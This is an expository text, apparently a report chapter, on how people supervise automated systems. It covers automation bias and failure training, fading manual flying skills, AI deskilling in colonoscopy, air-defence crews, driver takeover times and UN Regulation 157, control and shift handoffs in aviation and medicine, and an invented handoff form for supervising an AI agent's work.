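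One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on the crew experiment, describes automation bias as a shortcut that people take instead of looking for information themselves. A partner may offer another shortcut if each person assumes the other is looking. The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

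The participants were students, but a parallel NASA simulator study found automation bias in two-pilot crews too. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

None of this tests crew resource management, because nobody taught the students how to divide up the monitoring or challenge each other. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* describes research in which the captains of flight crews that made fewer errors put more of their plans into words, and asked for and used more information. This is a plausible reason to teach captains to talk through their plans, since a co-pilot who knows the plan can notice a departure from it. But the research compared crews with each other, and a captain who is already managing the flight well may have more time to talk. Johnson leaves open whether teaching specific ways of communicating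 would improve a crew's awareness.

Evaluations of crew resource management training have mostly relied on pilots' opinions of the course, questionnaires about their attitudes, and observation of crews in simulators. None of these can establish that trained crews have fewer accidents, and because airlines train all their crews, there is no untrained group for comparison. Crew resource management courses also may not teach active monitoring; Colgan Air's did not.

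### Practice with a machine that fails

In 2008 Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning trainees that a machine will make mistakes with letting them experience those mistakes in a simulator. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two small side tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check everything themselves by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

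The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. In a second session they practised with it, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the rest. The experimenter then told the second group how well they had detected the faults. Afterwards, all the students worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

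| Outcome in the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Students who had experienced failures in training did much better on the first missed fault than those who had only been warned, although each group had only about a dozen people. By the second, the warned students were doing almost as well, apparently because they had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice. The training therefore helped by letting people experience their first failure in a simulator. That matters a good deal in a cockpit or a chemical plant, where the first undetected fault may kill someone.

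The benefit did not extend to false diagnoses. About 74 percent of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who followed it had skipped at least one reading they needed to check it, but a fifth had looked at every reading that could have proved it wrong and still believed the aid.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, who exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead. Those trainees then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned to distrust the particular function that had failed. This is reasonable, because a good alarm can come with a poor diagnosis, but it means trainees need to experience each type of failure they may have to catch.

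A later experiment with 45 people suggests that training with only one kind of automation failure can leave operators badly prepared for another. Participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant whose automation either was fully reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. One week later, they faced both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with missed faults encountered a wrong diagnosis. The types of training also produced different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

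Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results qualify both claims, since training reduced errors without eliminating them. Explaining the bias reduced one kind of error by a third, but students who had learned about it still followed many wrong instructions. Experience of failure greatly reduced another kind at the moment when it was most likely, but some operators with that experience still missed faults. "Simple practice" also differs from practice with planted failures, because it usually means more time with a machine that works, which gives people little reason to check it.

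### The manual skills that fade

A person who catches a failure may then have to do the machine's work. Bainbridge expected operators to lose that ability through disuse. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that some parts of it last much better than others. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator, removing different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

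The pilots could still fly by hand, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) turned off. They almost never strayed off course on the arrival. They missed somewhat more of their assigned speeds by hand than on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The busy minutes after abandoning a landing were harder, and pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions.

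The pilots did worse at navigation. The flight management computer normally follows the route from one waypoint to the next. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart, a skill they had all learned early in training but no longer practised. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next.

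In the third test, which concerned diagnosis, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made three instruments malfunction. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 were seen to cross-check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. In the last test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, a more complete version of the failure on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning sounded, and eight of them set it off at least four times. Most correctly lowered the nose at the first warning. The pilots were good at detecting problems but weaker at working out what the machine was doing and what followed from it.

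Seven of the pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one. This comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a few pilots' memories of their training.

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors. Following what the computer is doing may keep pilots' navigation skills fresh, but it is equally possible that pilots with weaker skills find it harder to stay engaged.

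The researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not observe skills fading. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in an earlier experiment published in 1971, tested people before and after four months without flying and found the same division. People kept their ability to scan instruments and move the controls if they had learned these skills well, but they got worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

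This complicates the FAA's encouragement of hand flying. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director practises moving the controls, which is the skill least likely to fade. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp. They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, which a computer-based simulator may be good enough for. They also suggest monitoring the automation more actively, though they question whether people can improve much at watching a system that seldom fails.

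### Colonoscopy after AI

Some evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, some of which can become cancer. Computer-aided detection marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. If the doctor gets worse at searching without the marks, patients are at risk when the software misses a polyp or is unavailable.

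A Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025 seemed to show a loss of skill among doctors after their clinics introduced AI. It covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the introduction and others afterwards. Sánchez reports that the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp most relevant to cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

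But this was an observational comparison of two periods. The patients, the clinics' workload, or the way staff chose which patients to examine without AI may have differed between them. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, whose results would show what else had changed. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from studies like this one does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

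*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial covering 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They classed doctors as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

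| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but the experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. The figure of 36.3 percent is misleading as evidence that the inexperienced doctors kept about half of their gain, because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and patients, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI. The researchers had expected the doctors to learn from the software, but found neither lasting improvement nor loss.

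A loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one remains possible. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change. That is just below the 95 percent confidence intervals in the Norwegian trial, which run from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones.

The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, but in a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from small adenomas. Doctors could therefore get worse at spotting the smallest growths without changing the Norwegian figures. The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group. Its inexperienced doctors may have improved with practice between the first and last phases, which were more than a year apart on average, and this could have hidden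 some loss of skill. However, the researchers found no significant effect of time on detection.

Some doctors learn with AI from the start and have no earlier skill to lose. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with and without AI, and concluded that AI improved the quality of their colonoscopies. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could produce such a difference.

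Hospitals can treat the possible loss of skill as a training problem even though its size is uncertain. A clinic could adapt Bainbridge's remedy for plant operators and schedule some colonoscopies without AI. This would also let it measure unassisted performance, as Sánchez recommends. But inexperienced doctors would probably find fewer polyps on those days. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether such a schedule preserves skill.

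### What the organisation adds: Patriot and Aegis

A trained person still works within an organisation that chooses the machine's default settings and decides how many people watch it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify them automatically, and can fire without approval unless a person stops them. Both also have modes that leave identification and firing decisions to the crew.

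Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the Iraq war in 2003. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Automatic firing does not explain all of this, because in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator who was fully in the loop confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target.

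The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. This kind of arrangement can make individual training more useful, because an operator who has learned to doubt the machine also needs time to investigate and colleagues who expect questions, which a course can't provide.

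But the Navy had its own disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending. Giving more weight to people's judgment offers an organisation some protection against the machine's errors, but makes it more vulnerable to human error.

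The comparison cannot show that the Navy's approach is safer, or that training caused the difference. The two services had different missions and fought in different wars, and the incidents are 15 years apart. Nobody can calculate an error rate for either system without knowing how many aircraft it tracked and how often its crew overruled it. The Navy manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it may not describe how the Vincennes crew trained. Distrust of the equipment did not necessarily make crews slower to fire, either. Under the manual, sailors were to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the correct friendly signal.

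Even for Patriot alone, the cause is hard to isolate. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating rules. Better training might have led an operator to question a wrong identification, but the operator would still have been using those displays and rules.

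## Handing over control, from machine to person and between people

Training prepares supervisors to act, but they also need to understand the situation when they get control. A handoff is any transfer of control or responsibility, from machine to person or from one person to another. A takeover is a handoff in which a person resumes control from a machine. A driver taking over from a car may have a few seconds to understand the situation, with very little explanation available from the car, while a doctor starting a night shift has a few minutes for each patient and can question a colleague.

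### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver reads an email, and roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The takeover has roughly six steps:

1. The car sounds an alert and the driver notices it.
2. The driver looks up from the email to the road.
3. The driver works out that the lane is closing and where the other cars are.
4. The driver decides whether to brake or change lanes.
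5. The driver puts the phone down, takes the wheel and pedals, and steers or brakes.
6. The driver steadies the car in its new lane at a suitable speed.

The first five steps roughly follow the stages that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues describe in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). One of those stages is getting hands and feet back into position. In one of Zhang's experiments, moving the arms from another task to the wheel took longer than noticing the alert and thinking about it.

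Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the alert, or from the event itself if the car gives no alert, to the driver's first input. Many experiments count an input once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10 percent. The measurement therefore leaves out the sixth step. It also cannot show whether the driver completed the third, because a startled person can brake before understanding why.

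Some takeovers start without a request. The driver of a partially automated car must keep watching the road while the car steers, accelerates and brakes, and may have to notice unaided that the car has missed something. The copilots of Air France 447 also had to take over unexpectedly when the autopilot disconnected without first checking that they were ready.

### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest conditions, people only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, while in the slowest the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

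At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres each second. It travels about 98 metres in the average takeover time, 108 metres in 3 seconds and 361 metres in 10. Braking to a stop adds to these distances.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate what makes takeovers slower or faster.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
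|---|---|
| A long time available, against a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device, against not using one | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby, against none | 0.49 s slower |
| A hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 s slower |
| An alert, against no alert | 0.58 s faster |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate, against one they could not | 0.54 s faster |
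| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration, against a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of alert each rely on five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is well supported, but its size is uncertain. A statistical model that accounted for other differences between the experiments estimated the effect at a little over half a second, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 20 metres. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

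The largest figure in the table shows that drivers who have longer to respond take longer. People use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel, so the figure doesn't mean that extra time makes them worse. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found the same pattern. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when experimenters allowed 3 seconds, and 3.04 when they allowed 7. Takeover time depends partly on how much time the experimenters allow, so engineers cannot treat it as a direct measure of how long people need.

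A fast takeover can also be unsafe. Several experiments found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering sharply. If the driver in the roadworks example swerved into an occupied lane within a second, the takeover time would still count as excellent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for short takeover times and should try to give drivers more warning, for instance with longer-range sensors.

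The averages are probably too optimistic for real roads. Experimenters usually leave out drivers who never respond, so if nine people take 3 seconds each and the tenth hits the obstacle, the average is still 3 seconds. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the measured takeovers were not the driver's first. An owner might drive for months before first having to take over. The students in Bahner's experiment coped much better with a missed fault if they had encountered one in training, and earlier takeovers may have helped the drivers in the same way.

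Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. People may react faster when they are in real danger, so the simulator results could overstate response times. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are better at showing which conditions slow people down than at predicting exactly how long people will take to respond on a road.

Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. In conditions where drivers took longer on average, their times also varied more (a correlation of 0.82), so a factor that slows the typical driver probably slows some others much more. But the experiments include too few extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, to show how often a given warning time would lead to a crash. One earlier review concluded that less than 7 seconds was insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that 10 seconds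 seemed adequate, depending on the driver's state and the circumstances.

### What the car does if nobody responds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane without further input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

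When the system needs the driver to resume control, it must issue a request, called a transition demand, early enough for a safe transition. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load that has fallen from a truck, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car must also switch off any film, email or other distraction on its own screens, but it cannot do this on a phone in the driver's hand.

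The table shows what happens if the driver does nothing. The distances are for a car that holds 130 km/h for the first ten seconds, although the regulation allows it to slow down earlier.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Asks the driver to take over and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the demand more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
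| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, braking at 4 metres per second squared | About 524 m |

In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car stops by itself in the least dangerous place it can reach. If it can change lanes safely, it may pull onto the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, which protects the people inside from an uncontrolled crash but leaves a stationary car on a motorway. The car should not normally aim to brake harder than the rate in the table, so the stop may take longer. Once stopped, the car does not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot switch the system back on until they restart the engine.

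The ten seconds differ from the time experimenters give a driver before a simulated collision. Under the United Nations regulation, the car must keep driving during the transition, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision becomes imminent. A driver using partial automation has no such protection, because they are responsible for noticing the hazard from the start.

The exception is a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or faulty brakes. The car may then start stopping at once, and it may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still try to let the driver take over safely. The driver could therefore have the least help when they need it most, much as Bainbridge's plant operators took over only when conditions were already abnormal.

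The regulation also tries to prevent the car from giving control to someone who isn't ready. The system must monitor whether the driver is available, and it must tell the driver to take over (a "transition demand") if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within any 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after giving the last such signs could therefore sleep for up to 45 seconds before the demand. At 130 km/h, the car would have to drive itself safely for more than 1.6 kilometres in that time.

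To switch the system off with its button, the driver must do something deliberate, such as pressing it twice, and the car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering. These requirements help prevent an accidental press from leaving nobody in control. But sensors can only establish that the driver is awake, belted and holding the wheel, not that the driver understands why the car asked for help.

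This regulation may apply to fewer new cars in future. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal to exclude lane keeping systems already approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Exchanging the flight controls

When one person hands control to another, both may be wrong about who is in control, a problem the car's steering check is meant to avoid. According to the magazine Flying, the FAA attributes accidents and incidents to this confusion. Either nobody is at the controls, because each pilot thinks the other is flying, or both pilots try to fly. On Air France 447, both copilots moved their sidesticks at once.

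Pilots prevent this with a short spoken exchange. *Positive exchange of controls*, advice from the American pilots' association AOPA, gives one version. An instructor who wants to fly says "I have the controls," the student replies "You have the controls," and the instructor repeats "I have the controls." To give control to the student, they reverse the wording.

The first line announces the change, the second shows that the other pilot heard it and is letting go, and the third confirms that the new pilot heard the reply. Without the second line, a student with a poor headset connection might keep steering, and the instructor would have no way to know. Flight schools teach the exchange as a habit because pilots are most likely to skip it when they are surprised, which is also when both are most likely to reach for the controls.

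The exchange takes a few seconds and settles only who is flying. It works because both pilots have already been watching the same instruments. Someone who has just walked into the room needs to learn much more before they can safely take responsibility.

### The relief briefing in air traffic control

An air traffic controller going on a break has to hand over control of several moving aircraft to a colleague who wasn't there when the aircraft arrived. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) breaks this handoff into four stages. It is meant for controllers who, the FAA observes, brief each other in different ways and often forget relevant information, especially if they rely on memory.

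1. The incoming controller previews the position.
   - They go through a checklist and read the displays that show the status of equipment and any special conditions.
   - They look at the equipment, the traffic situation and the surroundings, and listen to the radio.
   - They match the aircraft they can see, and those due to arrive, with the flight information.
   - They tell the outgoing controller that they are ready for the briefing.
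2. The outgoing controller briefs them aloud.
   - The briefing starts with anything abnormal that the displays do not show, and anything else that needs explaining.
   - It then covers the traffic and the communication status of every known aircraft.
   - The incoming controller asks questions until they understand the situation, and the outgoing controller answers them fully.
3. Responsibility changes hands.
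   - The incoming controller states or otherwise indicates that they have taken over.
   - The outgoing controller releases the position and notes the time.
4. Both controllers review the position.
   - The incoming controller checks and updates what they have learned, and checks the equipment.
   - The outgoing controller goes back over the checklist, displays and written notes, and reports anything they left out.
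   - The outgoing controller watches for a while to see whether the new controller needs help, and provides or calls for it if so.
   - The outgoing controller signs the new one on and then signs off.

The order of the stages saves time and leaves less to remember. The incoming controller reads the routine information first, so the conversation can focus on what is unusual or changing. Responsibility moves only after that conversation, at a definite moment that both people recognise. In the last stage, the outgoing controller is still in the room and can add anything they forgot.

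Both controllers are equally responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the briefing. The person leaving must give a full account, and the person arriving must not accept the position until they are satisfied. This rule helps junior controllers, who might otherwise hesitate to delay a senior colleague's break with more questions. The FAA also tells controllers not to rush, and to take extra care when they combine or split positions and several people change over at once.

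In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, an article for pilots, a controller describes entering the radar room and noticing, before the handover conversation begins, whether the other controllers are leaning back and chatting or hunched over their screens, talking rapidly. No checklist includes this, but the newcomer can tell from it how much spare attention everyone has.

Checklists cover the facts that people are most likely to leave out. *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, a collection of practices from air traffic services, gives one with the initials PRAWNS:

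- Pressure, which pilots need in order to set their altimeters
- Roles, meaning who is responsible for this sector and the neighbouring ones
- Airports, including the runways in use
- Weather, such as visibility, wind and areas that pilots are avoiding
- Non-standard and priority information, such as a broken navigation aid
- Strips, the records that controllers keep for each flight

The FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011) explains that the agency changed the relief briefing after several events in which controllers and aircraft lost contact. The requirement to brief the communication status of every aircraft probably dates from this change. The controller taking over cannot tell from an aircraft's radar position whether it has stopped answering or has not yet called.

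The latest revision of the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), which took effect on 9 July 2026, tells controllers to keep the checklist displayed during every phase of the briefing. This suggests that having a checklist does not guarantee that people look at it. These revisions show how the FAA responds to problems, but they don't measure whether controllers make fewer errors afterwards. Medicine is a better place to look for that evidence.

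### I-PASS: a handoff for patients

Hospital doctors who work in shifts hand over responsibility for many patients at a time, often to someone who has never met those patients. Paediatricians in the United States and Canada developed a programme called I-PASS to standardise these handoffs. The name is an acronym for the five parts of the handoff. The example below is invented.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
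|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | "Watcher": stable now, but could get worse |
| P | Patient summary | A four-year-old who came in this morning with a severe asthma attack. She is still on oxygen but has improved since starting steroids. |
| A | Action list | Examine her breathing at 10 p.m. and decide whether she can have her inhaled medicine less often. |
| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | She may tire overnight. If she needs more oxygen or becomes drowsy, call the intensive care team. |
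| S | Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor summarises the case, asks questions and repeats what they have to do. |

The illness severity comes first so that the incoming doctor knows where to concentrate. In the contingency plan, the outgoing doctor passes on their expectations, which a list of test results does not contain. The final step works like the reply in the exchange of flight controls, but it tests more because the incoming doctor has to put the case into their own words. If they leave out the 10 p.m. examination, the outgoing doctor can correct them before going home.

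Besides teaching the mnemonic, the programme gave trainee doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play and simulation to practise handoffs. They could also study a computer module. Senior doctors learned to observe real handoffs and give feedback. Hospitals adopted a structured written document to support the spoken handoff, and ran a campaign with posters and other reminders.

In 2014, Starmer, Spector and colleagues published the main evaluation, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They studied 10,740 admissions to the children's wards of nine hospitals. Each hospital collected data for six months, took six months to introduce the programme, and then collected data for another six months. Nurses searched medical records and other reports for possible errors, and doctors who did not know which period each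 case came from classified them.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients, events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable, events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Length of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 min | 2.5 min |

Errors fell by 23 percent, or about one fewer for every 18 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30 percent. The time doctors spent talking did not increase significantly, and their handoffs included more of the information that the programme called for.

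The main weakness is that no hospital carried on without I-PASS during the same period, so anything else that made care safer over those months could have contributed to the fall in preventable harm. If patients had simply been less ill in the second period, harm that was not preventable would probably have fallen too, but it hardly changed. This does not rule out other safety improvements, which would also have reduced preventable harm.

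Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals but not at the other three. Every hospital introduced the whole programme, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the five-letter mnemonic and how much from training, observation and feedback. Handing out the mnemonic on a card is only part of the programme that Starmer and colleagues tested.

An earlier study at Boston Children's Hospital found a larger effect. *Rates of Medical Errors and Preventable Adverse Events Among Hospitalized Children Following Implementation of a Resident Handoff Bundle* (Starmer, Sectish and colleagues, 2013) reported a fall from 33.8 to 18.3 errors per 100 admissions. The study tested a forerunner of I-PASS in only two units, so the smaller effect across nine hospitals is a better guide to what an average hospital might expect.

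### Later results, including null findings

*Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program in Diverse Clinical Environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) later followed I-PASS in 32 hospitals, across internal medicine as well as paediatrics. Experienced outside mentors helped each hospital introduce it. The share of spoken handoffs with all five elements rose from 20 to 66 percent, and of written ones from 10 to 74 percent. Trainee doctors reported 47 percent fewer harmful events related to handoffs.

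This shows that quite different hospitals can change how their doctors hand over patients. It is weaker evidence that patients were safer, because the harm figures came from doctors' own reports and again compared one period with another. Doctors who were recently trained in handoffs may be less inclined to blame a handoff for a problem, or may recall such problems differently.

Two trials used a stronger design, the stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit eventually adopts the programme, but in a random order. Researchers can then compare, over the same months, units that have started with units still waiting, which helps separate the programme's effect from general improvement.

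*Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina* (Jorro-Barón and colleagues, 2021) tested the I-PASS handoff procedure in a trial across six units. Staff followed the procedure more closely, but the rate of preventable harm was about 60 events per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) tested an adapted version of I-PASS in a trial across eight American intensive care units. Clinicians felt better prepared for their shifts, but patients did not spend significantly less time in intensive care or on a ventilator.

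These null findings do not disprove the earlier result. Both trials were in intensive care, where nurses watch patients closely with the help of monitors and may catch what a poor handoff leaves out. On an ordinary ward at night, the incoming doctor's notes may be the only reminder that a child needs another examination. The trials also included few units, so they could have missed a modest benefit. In addition, time on a ventilator depends on much besides handoffs.

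Still, the better-controlled studies found less benefit. The most consistent finding across all the studies is that a structured programme changes what people tell each other. It is plausible that such a programme also reduces errors, and the evidence for this is good on children's wards, but hospitals cannot assume that errors will fall wherever staff complete all five parts.

### Handing over work that an AI has done

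Supervisors of AI systems also change shifts. A doctor may hand over a patient whose scan an AI model has read, and an engineer may go home while an AI agent, a program that takes many actions on its own to complete a long task, is still running. What follows is inferred from aviation and medicine, because the studies above tested handoffs of patients. Handoffs of an AI's work may fail in other ways.

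When a single case is handed over, the information most likely to be lost is who or what reached a conclusion. "Scan clear" in a patient's notes might mean that a radiologist examined the scan and found nothing, or that the software raised no alert and nobody looked any further. The second situation is the one that produces errors of omission, and an incoming doctor can't tell which happened unless someone writes it down. The handoff should therefore state what the AI concluded, what information it had, and whether a person independently reached the same conclusion. It should also mention anything that doesn't fit, such as a patient whose pain is getting worse despite the clear scan.

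After a nine-hour agent session, the record may contain thousands of actions, too many for an incoming supervisor to read. The supervisor needs to know which actions cannot be undone, what the agent may do without asking, and which jobs are still running. In the invented example below, an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new billing system. Its format adapts I-PASS and borrows the explicit transfer and final review from air traffic control.

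| Item | Entry at 5 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Severity | Watch closely. Tonight the agent may ask to change live records for the first time. |
| Summary | The goal is to move 48,000 records without altering any customer's balance. The agent has copied 31,000 into a test system. At 2:20 p.m. I found that it had misread the dates in 212 of them, and it reports that it has corrected these. |
| What a person has checked | I compared 200 randomly chosen records with the originals after the correction, and all matched. Nobody has checked the other 30,800. |
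| Permissions | The agent may read the old system and write to the test system. It may not write to the live system or email customers. |
| Still running | A backup of the live system, due to finish at 5:40 p.m. |
| Actions for the next shift | Check all 212 corrected dates. Compare the total balance in the old system with the total in the new one after the test copy is complete. Then decide whether to allow live copying. |
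| Contingencies | If the totals differ at all, pause the agent and call the head of billing. If it asks for live access before the backup finishes, refuse. |
| Receiver's synthesis | "The test copy isn't finished and most of it is unchecked. I check the dates and the totals first, and nothing goes live before the backup is done." |
| Transfer | The incoming supervisor says "I have the session" at 5:12 p.m. The outgoing supervisor reviews the form and stays until 5:25. |

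The entry on checking matters because "all matched" sounds more reassuring than it is. If the agent had left all 212 dates wrong, a random sample of 200 of the 31,000 records would still have missed every one of them about a quarter of the time. The incoming supervisor can work this out only because the form gives the sample size. A busy colleague would probably have accepted "I checked the records", which leaves out that number.

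The agent can summarise the full record in seconds, and it could usefully fill in the form's list of running jobs, provided someone checks the list against the systems themselves. But its account of its own work will omit any error it hasn't noticed. If the outgoing supervisor passes on that account unread, the incoming one may mistake it for a colleague's judgment. The outgoing supervisor should at least write the entries on what a person has checked and what worries them.

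Unlike controllers and doctors, supervisors of agents can often pause the work while they talk. An agent can stop until the new supervisor has accepted the session, much as the car stops when its driver does not respond. But a pause may not stop jobs that the agent has already started on other systems, so the form has to list them. In this example, the backup would continue, and the incoming supervisor would need to know that someone must check whether it succeeded.

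## Reviewing AI outputs: how often people catch the errors, and what helps

Much of the work that supervisors hand over between shifts is now checking AI outputs. The AI produces a score, diagnosis, draft or recommendation, and a person accepts, corrects or rejects it. The reviewer is in the loop, and the job is easier than a pilot's or a driver's in one respect, because nothing happens until the reviewer responds. Reviewers still miss a good share of the errors and reject some correct answers.

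### Errors that reviewers catch and errors they miss

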